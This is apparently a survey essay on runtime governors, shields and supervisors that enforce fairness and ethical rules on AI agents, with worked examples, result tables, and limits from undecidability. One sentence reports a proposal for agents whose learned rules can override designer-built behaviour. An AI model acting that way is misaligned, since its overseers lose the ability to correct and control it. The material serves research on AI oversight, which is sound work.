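Most research on algorithmic fairness is about whether a decision rule is fair on average over a population. Suppose the van has a 0.8 probability of reaching any given fault in time, whatever the district, and each district reports 50 faults a week. The rule treats the districts equally, but chance alone would push the gap between them above ten points in about one week in six. A biased rule can also produce similar results across districts in a given week.

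A governor that sees only one run cannot enforce fairness of the rule, because that is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs. It can enforce fairness of the record, which depends on the decisions the agent actually made by a fixed date, because it controls those decisions, although it does not control who turns up next.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) built the first governor of this kind in *Fairness Shields*. A classifier recommends accepting or rejecting each applicant, and the shield makes the final decision. They argue that checking fairness over fixed periods is realistic because regulators usually assess it yearly or quarterly.

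### How the fairness shield works

For each applicant, the shield receives a group *g*, a recommendation *r* and a cost *c* of overruling it. The designer sets the number of decisions in the period, *T*, and the largest permitted gap, κ, and supplies an estimate θ of the probability of each combination of *g*, *r* and *c*. For demographic parity, the shield keeps four counts, which record how many applicants from each group have appeared and how many it has accepted.

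After *T* decisions, the gap must be at most κ in every possible run. Among the shields that achieve this, the algorithm finds the one with the lowest expected total penalty for overruling.

It does so by dynamic programming, which solves the last decision first and works backwards. Let v(τ) be the lowest expected cost still to come after a record τ. At the end of the period, v is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. For shorter records,

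v(τ) = Σ θ(g, r, c) × min{ v(τ, follow r), v(τ, overrule r) + c },

where the sum runs over all possible next applicants. When an applicant arrives, the shield takes whichever of the two branches is cheaper. The infinite values work backwards too. If some order of arrivals could make a violation unavoidable after a certain decision, that decision has infinite cost and the shield never makes it.

Suppose a period has ten decisions and the permitted gap is 0.2. After nine decisions, the shield has accepted four of five applicants from group A and two of four from group B.

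| Last applicant | Gap if accepted | Gap if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 5/6 − 2/4 = 0.33 | 4/6 − 2/4 = 0.17 |
| From group B | 4/5 − 3/5 = 0.20 | 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.40 |

The shield accepts an applicant from B and rejects an applicant from A, whatever the classifier recommends. If all four combinations of group and recommendation are equally likely and overruling always has a cost of 1, the shield has to overrule the classifier half the time, so v is 0.5.

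One step earlier, B stands at two of three, and the ninth applicant comes from B with a recommendation to reject. Following the recommendation has no immediate cost but leads to the position above, where the expected cost is 0.5. Overruling it has an immediate cost of 1 and brings B to three of four, after which any last decision keeps the gap within 0.2. The shield therefore lets the rejection stand. If the cost of overruling for this applicant had been only 0.4, the shield would have accepted.

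The value v needs to be calculated only once for each set of four counts, because records with the same counts have the same value. A hundred decisions can produce only about 4.6 million different sets of counts. With one fixed cost, each step has eight possible combinations of group, recommendation and final decision, so a hundred steps give about 10⁹⁰ records, far too many to calculate v for each one. Cano and colleagues computed such a shield in about a second.

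An inaccurate θ makes the interventions less efficient than they could be but doesn't affect the guarantee, provided that θ gives every applicant who might appear some probability. A suitable shield always exists, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone keeps the gap at zero. Lopsided arrivals can force the shield close to one of these extremes. If the first 99 of 100 applicants come from A and the last comes from B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 100%. With a limit of 0.1, the shield must therefore have accepted at most 10% or at least 90% of A before that last applicant arrives. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the doctoral thesis that develops this work, concedes that planning for such unlikely orders can make a shield too conservative.

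### Is that fair to the last applicant?

In the example, the shield would accept a person in tenth place who belonged to B but reject one with the same merits who belonged to A. This is the greatest possible difference in treatment as individual fairness measures it. Two members of B with the same merits could also be treated differently, since the shield rejected one in ninth place and would accept the other in tenth. This second inequality is easier to defend if people arrive in random order, because both then had the same chance before the queue formed.

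The first inequality is defensible if the classifier is biased against B. Its recommendation to reject would then be poor evidence about the applicant, and overruling it might correct an injustice. But if B had fewer qualified applicants in this batch of ten, the shield passes over a better applicant to meet the fairness requirement. The shield cannot distinguish these cases because it receives only a group, a recommendation and a cost, with no information about anyone's merits.

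The cost of overruling the classifier can supply some of the missing information. In one example from Cano and colleagues, a company hires a customer service team in a bilingual country, and this cost is high for clearly good or bad candidates and low for borderline ones. The shield then tends to intervene early, on borderline cases. But by the last applicant, one decision may have infinite cost, and the shield will then choose the other, however high its finite cost.

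Order can also favour particular people. Dwork and Ilvento describe a company that considers candidates in sequence and stops when it has hired someone. Friends and relatives of employees hear of the job first, so they come early, and the result can be very unfair even if the company judges each candidate fairly. One remedy is to shuffle the candidates before judging them. This can also work when candidates arrive one at a time, but only if the company knows how many there will be.

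The repair company cannot shuffle its faults, but unlike a classifier that sees one applicant at a time, its manager can often choose among several open southern jobs. A governor can require a southern visit and still let the manager pick the most urgent job there, so merit still counts within the group.

### What enforcement costs

Cano and colleagues tested the shield on four standard datasets about income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending. They trained classifiers with five methods, four of them designed to reduce bias, and set limits of between 0.05 and 0.2 on the gap. Without a shield, more than 40% of the runs broke the limit for demographic parity and 65% broke it for equal opportunity. No run broke either limit with the shield.

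At a limit of 0.1, the shield for demographic parity usually reduced accuracy by less than 3%, and by about 9% at worst. The shield for equal opportunity reduced accuracy by between 1% and 21% on three of the datasets, and by more than 50% on the fourth, German Credit. About 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks, so rejecting every applicant would be right about 30% of the time. The unshielded classifier is right about 75% of the time, so rejecting everyone would be a relative loss of 60%, close to the loss with the shield. Rejecting everyone satisfies the definition of equal opportunity but helps no applicant, and the shield may have met the limit by coming close to doing that. Raising the limit to 0.2 cut the loss on German Credit to between 25% and 38%.

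"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset. If the data record biased decisions, some of the lost accuracy may be an improvement.

### Fair weeks that add up to an unfair year

An auditor may want a company's cumulative record, counted from the first quarter, to be fair at the end of every quarter. Cano and colleagues propose three ways to achieve this, each of which can fail.

**Repeating the same shield** in every period is the simplest method. Suppose one member of A and 49 members of B apply in the first period, and the shield rejects them all. In the second period, 49 members of A and one of B apply, and the shield accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period, but over both periods A's acceptance rate is 98% and B's is 2%. The method is sure to work only if the two groups are equally large in every period.

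Keeping each group's rate in a fixed band, say between 45% and 55%, avoids this. If a group's rate stays in the band in every period, its overall rate must be in the band too, so the gap can never exceed ten points. But a group can be too small to reach the band. If only three members apply, its rate can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. A band ten points wide needs at least ten applicants from each group per period. When a period can no longer meet this condition, the shield stops intervening until the next period.

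**Computing a new shield for each period** takes the whole history into account, but it cannot always keep the two groups' acceptance rates within the limit. Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and a new period of 100 applicants begins when group A has had one of two applicants accepted and group B 49 of 98. If the next 99 applicants all come from B, the shield must keep B's rate near 50% in case the last applicant is also from B. But if the last applicant is from A, A's rate moves to a third or two thirds, far more than five points from B's. In such cases this shield may also stop intervening.

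The tests covered ten periods of 50 decisions each. The table shows the share of runs that stayed fair and, for a limit of 0.1, the range of accuracy losses across datasets.

| Method | Fair runs, demographic parity | Fair runs, equal opportunity | Accuracy loss, demographic parity | Accuracy loss, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield repeated | 95.7% | 100% | 2–9% | 3–62% |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% | 6–12% | 3–11% |
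| New shield each period | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2% | 2–14% |

The repeated shield did well although its condition never held, so the bad combinations seem to be rare in these data. The fixed band did worst. Its low accuracy loss for equal opportunity doesn't count in its favor, because the condition on group sizes held in only 4.1% of cases and the shield was often inactive. The third method clearly works best, but its guarantee for equal opportunity applied in only about half the cases, and it succeeded in the rest without a guarantee.

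Every version assumes that past decisions don't change who applies. Cano Córdoba names this as a limitation, and it could matter in the van example. If southern customers wait too long, some may stop reporting faults, which could make the south's figures improve.

### Nudging instead of forcing

The fairness shield can leave decisions alone for most of a period and then determine the last few. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces this abrupt change with a probability of intervening. An energy shield leaves alone any decision that moves the current gap towards a chosen value, the pivot. If a decision moves the gap away from the pivot, the shield reverses it with probability ζ, which is zero at the pivot and grows with distance from it. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.3 when the last applicant from B is considered. If the pivot is 0 and ζ is the square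 of the gap, the shield would reverse a recommendation to reject that applicant only 9% of the time, and the period would probably end with a gap of 0.4.

An energy shield thus gives up certainty at the deadline, and in exchange it controls where the record settles in the long run. The simplest case has one rate instead of a gap between two. If a classifier accepts a share *p* of cases, the shielded rate converges to a lower value *m* exactly when

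ζ(m) = (p − m) / p.

To bring an acceptance rate of 65% down to 50%, the shield must reverse about 23% of acceptances when the rate is 50%. That is 15% of all decisions, the minimum any shield would have to change. The pivot must be below 50% because the classifier keeps pushing the rate up and the shield does not intervene at the pivot. A similar theorem holds for the gap between two groups.

In the short run, the shield keeps the gap within a wider range with high probability. The general formula for this probability gives only a weak guarantee for a small operation. For two equally large groups, a target gap of zero and a permitted range of ten points either way, it puts the risk of leaving that range below 5% only after at least 23,600 decisions. At 70 faults a week, the van would take more than six years to make that many. The formula gives only an upper bound on the risk, and the method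 for designing a shield calculates the early decisions exactly. Even so, a company that must publish a figure every Friday needs the hard limit more than convergence.

Cano and colleagues compared the energy shield with two of the older shields on three datasets, with 500 applicants in each run. The older shields had a limit of 0.15. The energy shield had the same limit for the short term and a stricter target of 0.075 for the long term.

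| Shield | Average gap after a third of the run | Average gap at the end | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Same shield repeated | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| New shield each period | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest average gap, but it intervened four times as often as the shield that recomputes its plan. Only the energy shield had the stricter target, so the comparison shows that each shield roughly worked as designed but does not establish that one is better. In one of the 18 settings, the energy shield's final gap averaged 0.095, above its long-run target.

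A manager can also learn to correct an imbalance without a governor. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Jiang and Lu train several agents that share limited resources. Each agent has a controller that switches between sub-policies, one of which seeks resources. The controller's reward combines fairness with efficiency. After training, the controller tended to pick the resource-seeking sub-policy when its agent had received less than the average, and the others when its agent had received more. Adding the same hierarchy to rival methods generally improved them, but they still used resources less fully and shared them less evenly than Jiang and Lu's method. This is an early sign that fairness can be easier to learn at the manager's level. The method doesn't guarantee fairness, because nothing stops an agent from taking too much. It also evens out shares among agents, whereas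 the repair company wants fairness among customers.

### What the manager's count leaves out

All these shields are designed for cases where the decision itself is the benefit, such as accepting an applicant for a loan or a job. But when the van's manager picks a customer's repair, the customer may still not get it.

Suppose the manager assigns 100 visits, 50 to each district. The worker completes the repair on 95% of northern visits and 80% of southern ones, perhaps because southern houses have older pipes. A governor that counts assignments reports that the districts are treated equally, but the north gets 47.5 repairs on average and the south gets 40.

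If the worker reports its results, the governor can count completed repairs instead. Sending about 46 visits to the north and 54 to the south then gives each district about 43 repairs and lowers the total by less than one. But a southern customer who takes a morning off work for the visit still has a one in five chance of getting no repair, compared with one in twenty in the north. The 15-point gap in success rates remains because it arises inside the option, which the manager-level governor does not control.

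Adding a return visit to the options could help. If a second southern visit succeeds as often as the first, sending the van back after each failure would raise the share of visited southern faults that eventually get repaired to 96%. Fifty southern faults would then need 60 visits, and some customers would wait twice. If the van failed because it lacks a tool for old pipes, a second visit would fail too, and only changing the worker or its equipment would close the gap.

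### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Testing the manager and the worker separately can miss unfairness in the combined result. Suppose each district reports 100 faults, half of them easy and half hard, and the van has time for 50 in each. The manager picks the easy faults in the north and the hard ones in the south. The worker repairs 95% of easy faults and 60% of hard ones, in either district. Both districts get the same number of visits, and the worker does equally well on the same kind of fault in each, but the north gets 47.5 repairs on average and the south gets 30.

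Dwork and Ilvento prove a general result of this kind for tasks that compete for the same person. For example, a customer might be allowed at most one visit a week, either an emergency repair or a routine boiler check, with emergencies taking priority. Two customers have the same claim to a boiler check, so the check scheduler gives both a probability of 0.6. Their pipes differ, so the emergency scheduler gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1. Each scheduler treats the two fairly for its own task, but the first customer gets a boiler check with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.6 = 0.54.

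No other rule for settling the conflict would remove the problem in general. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks with nontrivial distance measures, some pair of individually fair classifiers will become unfair when they compete. As evidence that this occurs in practice, they cite a study in which job advertisements meant to be neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers competed more strongly for some groups' attention.

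They also propose a remedy: draw the task at random first, then run only the classifier for that task. If each task has probability 0.5, both customers get a boiler check with probability 0.3. This wastes capacity, because the first customer's chance of an emergency repair falls from 0.5 to 0.25. That loss may be tolerable when the tasks are showing advertisements, but not when they include repairing burst pipes.

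Testing the parts can also suggest bias when the whole system is fair. An auditor who saw only the manager's 46 and 54 visits might call them biased, although they equalise completed repairs. Dwork and Ilvento therefore advise measuring fairness on the outcome that matters to people. For a student, that may be an offer from at least one college and enough money to accept it, which a check on each college's admissions would not measure.

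Even when a governor counts the right outcome, it checks fairness only for the groups that somebody has named. In one of their examples, an employer achieves parity by race and by gender but still treats parents of a particular race and gender unfairly. The van could likewise meet its southern target by serving only the streets closest to the depot. Unless the governor has a separate counter for the estate at the far end of the district, customers there could wait all year without the governor recording a violation.

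## Stating what the governor should check

A governor enforces the rule that somebody wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. For example, a count of visits by district misses an estate that nobody thought to name. Even the van's school rule, which fits in one sentence, needs several translations before a governor can check it, including one into predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a course of action.

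| Step | School-road version | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From norm to rule | "Do not endanger children near the school" becomes "keep off the road past the school from 8:00 to 15:00" | Children who arrive at 7:50 get no protection, and the ban continues through the holidays |
| From rule to predicate | "Keep off the road" becomes "the route contains no part of map segment 114 during those hours" | A route through the lane at the school's back gate passes |
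| From predicate to report | The van's clock supplies the time, and the worker reports the streets it used | Nobody puts the clock forward in spring, so at 8:30 it shows 7:30 |

A rule with the wrong hours and a slow clock are separate faults, and fixing one does not correct the other. The last step is hardest for a manager-level check, because the check on a route happens before the van leaves and the only later information is what the worker reports.

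Published systems have often avoided this step. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the working examples of the time, including Arkin's governor, and found that they either used very simple methods to turn sensor data into logical facts or were given the facts ready-made.

### The house that would not evacuate

Errors in the middle of the chain can escape even the people who make them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one from their own work on a smart home that can switch on the lights and tell people to leave. Its program follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. An action is permissible only if:

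- the action itself is not bad;
- none of its intended consequences is bad, and at least one is good;
- no bad consequence is a means to a good one;
- the values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. In a fire at night, people can leave only if they can see, so the house should switch on the lights and evacuate them, for a total value of 9. But the program ruled out the evacuation because it used a consequence with a negative value, the lights being on, as the means to a good one. The printed example also seems to break the second condition, since it lists that negative consequence as intended.

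The designers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to something that helps nobody escape, so the third condition no longer rules out the action. This result comes only from redrawing the causal diagram, since the house and the fire are unchanged.

Each line of the original model looked reasonable, so a customer could easily have approved it. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people concerned is not enough, and they recommend two kinds of test. The first checks whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly. The smart home could pass that test but fail the second, which runs the program on scenarios where people agree about the right answer, such as "the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night".

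### What counts as breaking a rule

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues use additional rules to specify how a rule becomes a predicate. Their agent plays Pac-Man, a game in which a character collects food in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the character can eat the ghosts for extra points. The supervisor adds a norm against eating them.

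The learned policy chooses among five actions: north, south, east, west and stop. None of these is "eating a ghost", so the supervisor needs rules of the form "in context *c*, *x* counts as *y*". Moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and is at most one cell away from the cell to the north. This rule is deliberately cautious, since the ghost may move elsewhere. The supervisor removes every action that counts as a violation, and the policy picks the best remaining action. For the van, a similar rule could count a late departure by the school road as using that road in school hours.

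The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule opposes it. So a programmer can add an exception without rewriting the original rule or retraining the policy.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor in batches of 100 games. The table shows the results for a policy that had learned to hunt edible ghosts.

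| Norms | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.81 | 87% | 1,504 |
| Eat no ghosts | 0 | 0 | 92% | 1,212 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 0.01 | 0.79 | 94% | 1,414 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, and avoid "danger" | 0 | 0.88 | 87% | 1,336 |

The supervisor is clearly effective with a policy that would otherwise violate the norm. The score in the second row is lower mostly because of the norm, since ghosts account for 800 of the 2,170 points available.

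Neufeld and colleagues added the rule about "danger" later, after reading the supervisor's records of violations. If a power pellet and the blue ghost are in the same place, Pac-Man can eat both in one move. Before the move the ghost is not yet edible, so no rule classifies the move as eating a ghost. They compare this to an agent that does wrong because it cannot recognise the wrong. They marked four places in the maze as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost is near. The number of blue ghosts eaten fell from one in 100 games to none, which could be chance, but the example shows how a readable record helps people find a missing rule after a violation has occurred.

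### GRACE: permitted kinds of action

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose a governor whose rules apply to whole courses of action. They distinguish three levels. A primitive action is something the agent does directly, such as dialling a number. A macro action is a sequence of primitive actions together with the states they lead to, much like the trace of one option. A macro-action type is a condition that a macro action either meets or does not, such as "protects the patient's data", so many macro actions can belong to one type.

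GRACE divides an agent into three modules. Given an observation *o*, they work in order:

Φ = M(o),  a′ = D(Φ, o),  a = G(a′, Φ, o).

The moral module M determines Φ, the set of permitted macro-action types. The decision-making module D contains the original agent, which may be a neural network, and proposes the primitive action *a′* that best serves its task within those types. The guard G then lets *a′* through, rejects it or suggests an alternative. The relation it checks is

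a ⊨ₛ φ,

which means that action *a*, in state *s*, accords with type φ.

The moral module derives the permitted types from reasons, which are facts that count for or against a course of action. It stores them as defaults, which are rules of the form P(X) → φ(X). Such a rule means that if fact P holds of X, there is a reason to act in way φ towards X. A priority order settles some of the conflicts between defaults. Jahn and colleagues take this structure from the philosopher John Horty and add a moral adviser, which is a person, committee or other authority that comments on particular cases. When the agent does something wrong, the adviser names the action, the type of action the agent should have taken, and the reason for taking it.

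### The therapy assistant

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary therapy assistant built on a language model. It starts with two defaults:

1. If data are sensitive, protect them.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This takes priority over the first default.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The message contains no request, so only the first default applies, and the patient's location is sensitive. The only permitted type is then "protect the location", which rules out telling the emergency services where to go. The decision-making module can do nothing useful and stays idle, which the guard allows because staying idle discloses nothing.

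The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the risk, because harm was foreseeable. The moral module checks whether reporting was among the types of action it had permitted. It was not, so the fault lies in the defaults rather than in the other two modules. The moral module adds a third default, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above every default that applied in the criticised case, which here is only confidentiality.

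A second message repeats the first and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting outranks confidentiality, but it has no ranking against the patient's wish, because the case that the adviser corrected involved no such wish. The moral module therefore permits both types and returns the choice to the decision-making module. In the example, the decision-making module proposes a call to report the risk, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service.

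The correction produces a readable rule with a known reason, which would be hard to get from a retrained network. But it helps only later patients, not the first. It is also narrow, since one extra sentence from the patient, as in the second message, reopens the question.

One advantage of handing the choice back is that the decision-making module may judge the seriousness of the danger better than a short list of rules would. But that module is built to perform its task. If its designers had trained it to keep patients satisfied, it might respect the patient's wish, and the guard would allow that too. The moral module could instead alert a person whenever it finds an unresolved conflict, though a patient on the way to the park cannot wait long for an answer.

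### Why the guard inspects single actions

"Report the risk" describes a kind of action, but the agent has to dial a particular number. If it dials the patient's employer, it discloses the patient's condition without getting help. The moral module cannot prevent this because it finishes before the agent picks a number. Jahn and colleagues also doubt that a partly neural decision-making module can offer firm guarantees, so they put a separate guard after it.

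A governor placed only at the top of a hierarchy gets the moral module's inputs but not the guard's, so it has to rely on a measured safety score for each option or a second check below the manager.

The first word of a message may begin a disclosure or a harmless reply, so the guard has to judge whether the sequence so far can still become an instance of a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues expect this judgment to be exact in some applications and only probabilistic in others.

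Their condition also needs tightening. The guard requires an action to accord with *some* permitted type, which makes sense when two types conflict and the agent can satisfy only one. But suppose the van must keep off the school road and also respect the weight limit on the old bridge. The van can do both, yet the condition, read literally, would allow an overloaded van on the bridge because it is keeping off the school road. When requirements do not conflict, the guard should check that an action satisfies all of them.

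GRACE is still mostly a design. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are building a full open-source version. They have not yet chosen a logical language for the macro-action types or generated guards from it automatically. They also leave three evaluations for later: how much the governor reduces task performance and adds computing time, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, and whether real human advisers can teach it. The therapy example therefore illustrates how the reasoning should work without measuring how often it would work correctly.

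### When no option is permitted

Some governors rank the violations when every choice breaks a rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built such an agent, called Ethan, for unmanned aircraft. Ethan uses its ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are ethical, until none applies or the current one fails. It then requests new plans from a planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

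Each concern has a rank, and violating a higher-ranked concern is graver. The agent picks the plan whose gravest violation has the lowest rank. If two plans tie, it picks the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and airport equipment, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and harming people, and continuing straight risks damaging a manned aircraft. The agent turns left into the runway lights.

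The paper's program listing reverses these ranks, giving 4 to the aircraft itself and 1 to the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight on. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the error may be only in the printed listing, but it shows how easily a correct policy can be coded incorrectly.

In such situations, the supervisor for Pac-Man scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and offers the policy the highest-scoring actions. This matters for the van on the Thursday of the burst pipe if roadworks also close the ring road. Taking the school road might break the school rule, and going to the boiler or waiting at the depot would break the fairness rule.

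- **Counting** gives a tie, because each choice violates one rule. The manager then takes its favourite, the school road.
- **GRACE without a priority** between the two rules would also leave the choice to the manager, with the same result.
- **Ranking** the school rule above the fairness rule excludes the school road, and the manager takes the boiler.

Ranking is therefore the best of these for a company that knows which of its rules matters most. But Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how severe or likely the violation is, so a remote risk to one person outweighs the certain loss of every runway light.

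### What the proofs cover

Ranked choices are also easy to verify. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to show that their agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". They checked its choice of emergency landing site for every combination of four sites: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

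Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, modelled a robot on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two simulated people who might walk into it. The robot could save them by getting in their way. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They did prove a property of the robot's beliefs, roughly that if it believes the first person is in danger and that a safe path exists, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen in.

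A robot with a broken camera would satisfy this property even if people fell into the hole. Similarly, the labels in the aircraft scenarios came from planners that Dennis and colleagues had written by hand for each case. The proofs are sound evidence that the last part of the decision works, but they take as given which plans endanger people, and deciding that is usually harder.

### Duties and thresholds

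Like Schneider's monitor, the guard cannot enforce a duty just by refusing. If reporting is the only permitted type, the guard can reject idleness, but the patient still gets no help. The designer also has to give the guard an action it can take by itself and specify when to take it.

Many rules also contain an unstated threshold. The assistant's third default applies when harm is "foreseeable", so somebody has to decide how probable harm must be to count. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a patient in real danger, and a detector flags 90% of these messages and 2% of the others. It would produce about 21 reports per 1,000 messages, and only about one would concern a patient in danger. A higher threshold for reporting would better protect the confidentiality of the other twenty patients, but it would miss more of the people who need help.

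With the school road, a false alarm leads to a detour. A single threshold would therefore be wrong for most rules. Setting the threshold for each rule is a moral decision that a programmer should not make alone.

### Who may change a rule

Jahn and colleagues give the moral adviser the final say but do not specify who that is. They mention users, overseers, expert committees and systems of professional norms. If patients could be the adviser, one of them could teach the assistant never to report anything. At the repair company, a dispatcher might be allowed to correct the map segment but not the fairness limit or the hours of a legal ban. Arkin's governor used a two-key rule for the laws of war to separate such powers.

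Advisers can also contradict each other. Suppose one adviser later objects that the assistant reported a patient who planned to skip a meal, and wants confidentiality to come first. The priority order cannot place each rule above the other, so somebody has to split the harm rule, for instance into serious and minor harm. For conflicts like this, *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a configurable priority order, with an explanation of how each conflict was resolved. It also proposes verification at every stage of an AI system's development.

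A check before deployment does not cover rules that an agent acquires afterwards. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) therefore proposes that agents check themselves while they run. Each of her constraints specifies the events that trigger a check, the condition that should hold and, optionally, a repair if it fails. She also envisages agents whose learned ethical rules can override behaviour that their designers built in, which could correct a designer's mistake or introduce a new one.

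Dennis and Fisher suggest a useful safeguard in which the system re-runs its standard scenarios after learning a rule and raises a flag if the answers have changed for the worse. For example, if a house learned to save electricity, the re-run would test whether it still evacuates people at night. The method protects only against mistakes that resemble one of these scenarios.

### Explicit rules or learned judgement

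The main argument for explicit rules is that people can read, dispute and change them one at a time. Neufeld and colleagues add that when ethical values are part of the training, even a small change in their definition requires retraining the policy. Jahn and colleagues point to Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements from crowd workers. It predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases, and nobody can correct a network's bias by editing a line of text.

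A strong argument for learned judgement is that nobody can list in advance everything that matters. The therapy assistant's two defaults looked sensible until a patient mentioned a park. A model that had learned from many conversations might have recognised the emergency without a rule for it. Defenders of explicit rules can reply that defaults permit exceptions and that an adviser can add new ones case by case. But that reply accepts that the defaults will fail the first time an unforeseen case arises, as they did in the park example.

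Explicit rules still depend on learned judgement. GRACE uses the predicate "harm is foreseeable", for example, and some model has to determine whether a message satisfies it. If that model is biased, the logic will pass on the bias and make the result look justified. But the question is at least narrower. Testers can collect messages and measure how often a detector recognises a threat of self-harm, while "did the assistant behave ethically?" is much harder to score. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes one attempt, a test that a system passes if its choices are similar enough to those of an ethicist, although such a test can't catch errors that the ethicist would also make.

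Some systems combine the two. GenEth, described in Dennis and Fisher's survey, learns from ethicists' verdicts on individual cases but stores the result as inequalities. It scores two actions on features such as privacy and safety and compares the differences, so it can show which difference decided the choice. In one simulation, a robot used eight such features to choose between actions like charging its battery and reminding a patient to take medicine. According to Jahn and colleagues, adding symbolic reasoning to Delphi made its judgements more consistent.

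A manager-level check should use written rules for what follows from a fact and, where necessary, a learned model to recognise the fact. The company can forbid a road with a written rule, but it may need a neural network to tell from a customer's message whether a fault is urgent. This works as long as somebody measures the model's errors separately. If nobody can agree on the predicates the rules depend on, explicit rules offer little more than the appearance of control.

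### Does undecidability rule out a perfect checker?

Even with agreed rules and perfect sensors, there is a mathematical limit to what a governor can check. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) shows this with a railway example. An engineer whom the authorities suspect of sabotage delivers software that controls the points, along with its source code. A robot has to decide whether the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. If it could, the engineer must stay in custody; if not, the robot must let her go. All the information is available and one choice is clearly right, but no program can choose correctly for every possible piece of software.

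The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it to build another program that predicts its own behaviour and then does the opposite.

For any program B and input *y*, we can write railway software that runs B on *y* for *n* steps when it receives a signal of length *n*. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track; otherwise, it sends the train elsewhere. The software always finishes in time roughly proportional to *n*, but some signal leads to disaster if and only if B eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always judge whether such software can cause a disaster would therefore solve the halting problem.

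*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) generalises the argument using Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. But Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formalism for traits such as "moral" or "contained" and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether a machine has them. Deciding whether a machine has such a trait is therefore not necessarily impossible.

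Even without Fox's objection, the result applies only to a single checker that must give the right answer about every program. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the failures might be rare and contrived, and that it is hard to define a "typical" program. They also warn that governments could misuse the theorem to excuse a weapon's crimes as mathematically unavoidable.

One way to avoid the problem is to check each action instead of the whole program, as a guard on primitive actions does. It may be impossible to tell whether the software will ever send a train onto the closed track, but a simple interlock on the points can block the command if it comes.

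Another option is to refuse whatever lacks a proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Such a checker never approves a program that violates the specification, but it rejects some harmless ones. In the railway story, this might keep an innocent engineer in custody forever. The approach also helps less with a rule like the van's fairness limit, because a refusal can itself break the rule.

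The third way is to restrict the plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) checks plans in a model with a finite number of true-or-false variables and a fixed set of actions. A program can work through any such plan and compare its final state, or each of its actions, with an ethical principle. If the van's manager makes eight decisions a day with ten options each time, it has 100 million possible plans, a large but finite number. Melo, Máximo and colleagues similarly argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that designers should build systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned, and should require every run to end.

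Restriction removes the undecidability but not the other difficulties. Thirty true-or-false variables allow about a billion states, so a complete check can take too long even when it is possible in principle. The model may also leave out the lane behind the school. The list of options limits the manager only if each option limits the worker. If one option is "install whatever software the boiler's manufacturer sends", the governor again faces the question from the railway robot example.

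## Checks on plans and delegated tasks in language-model agents

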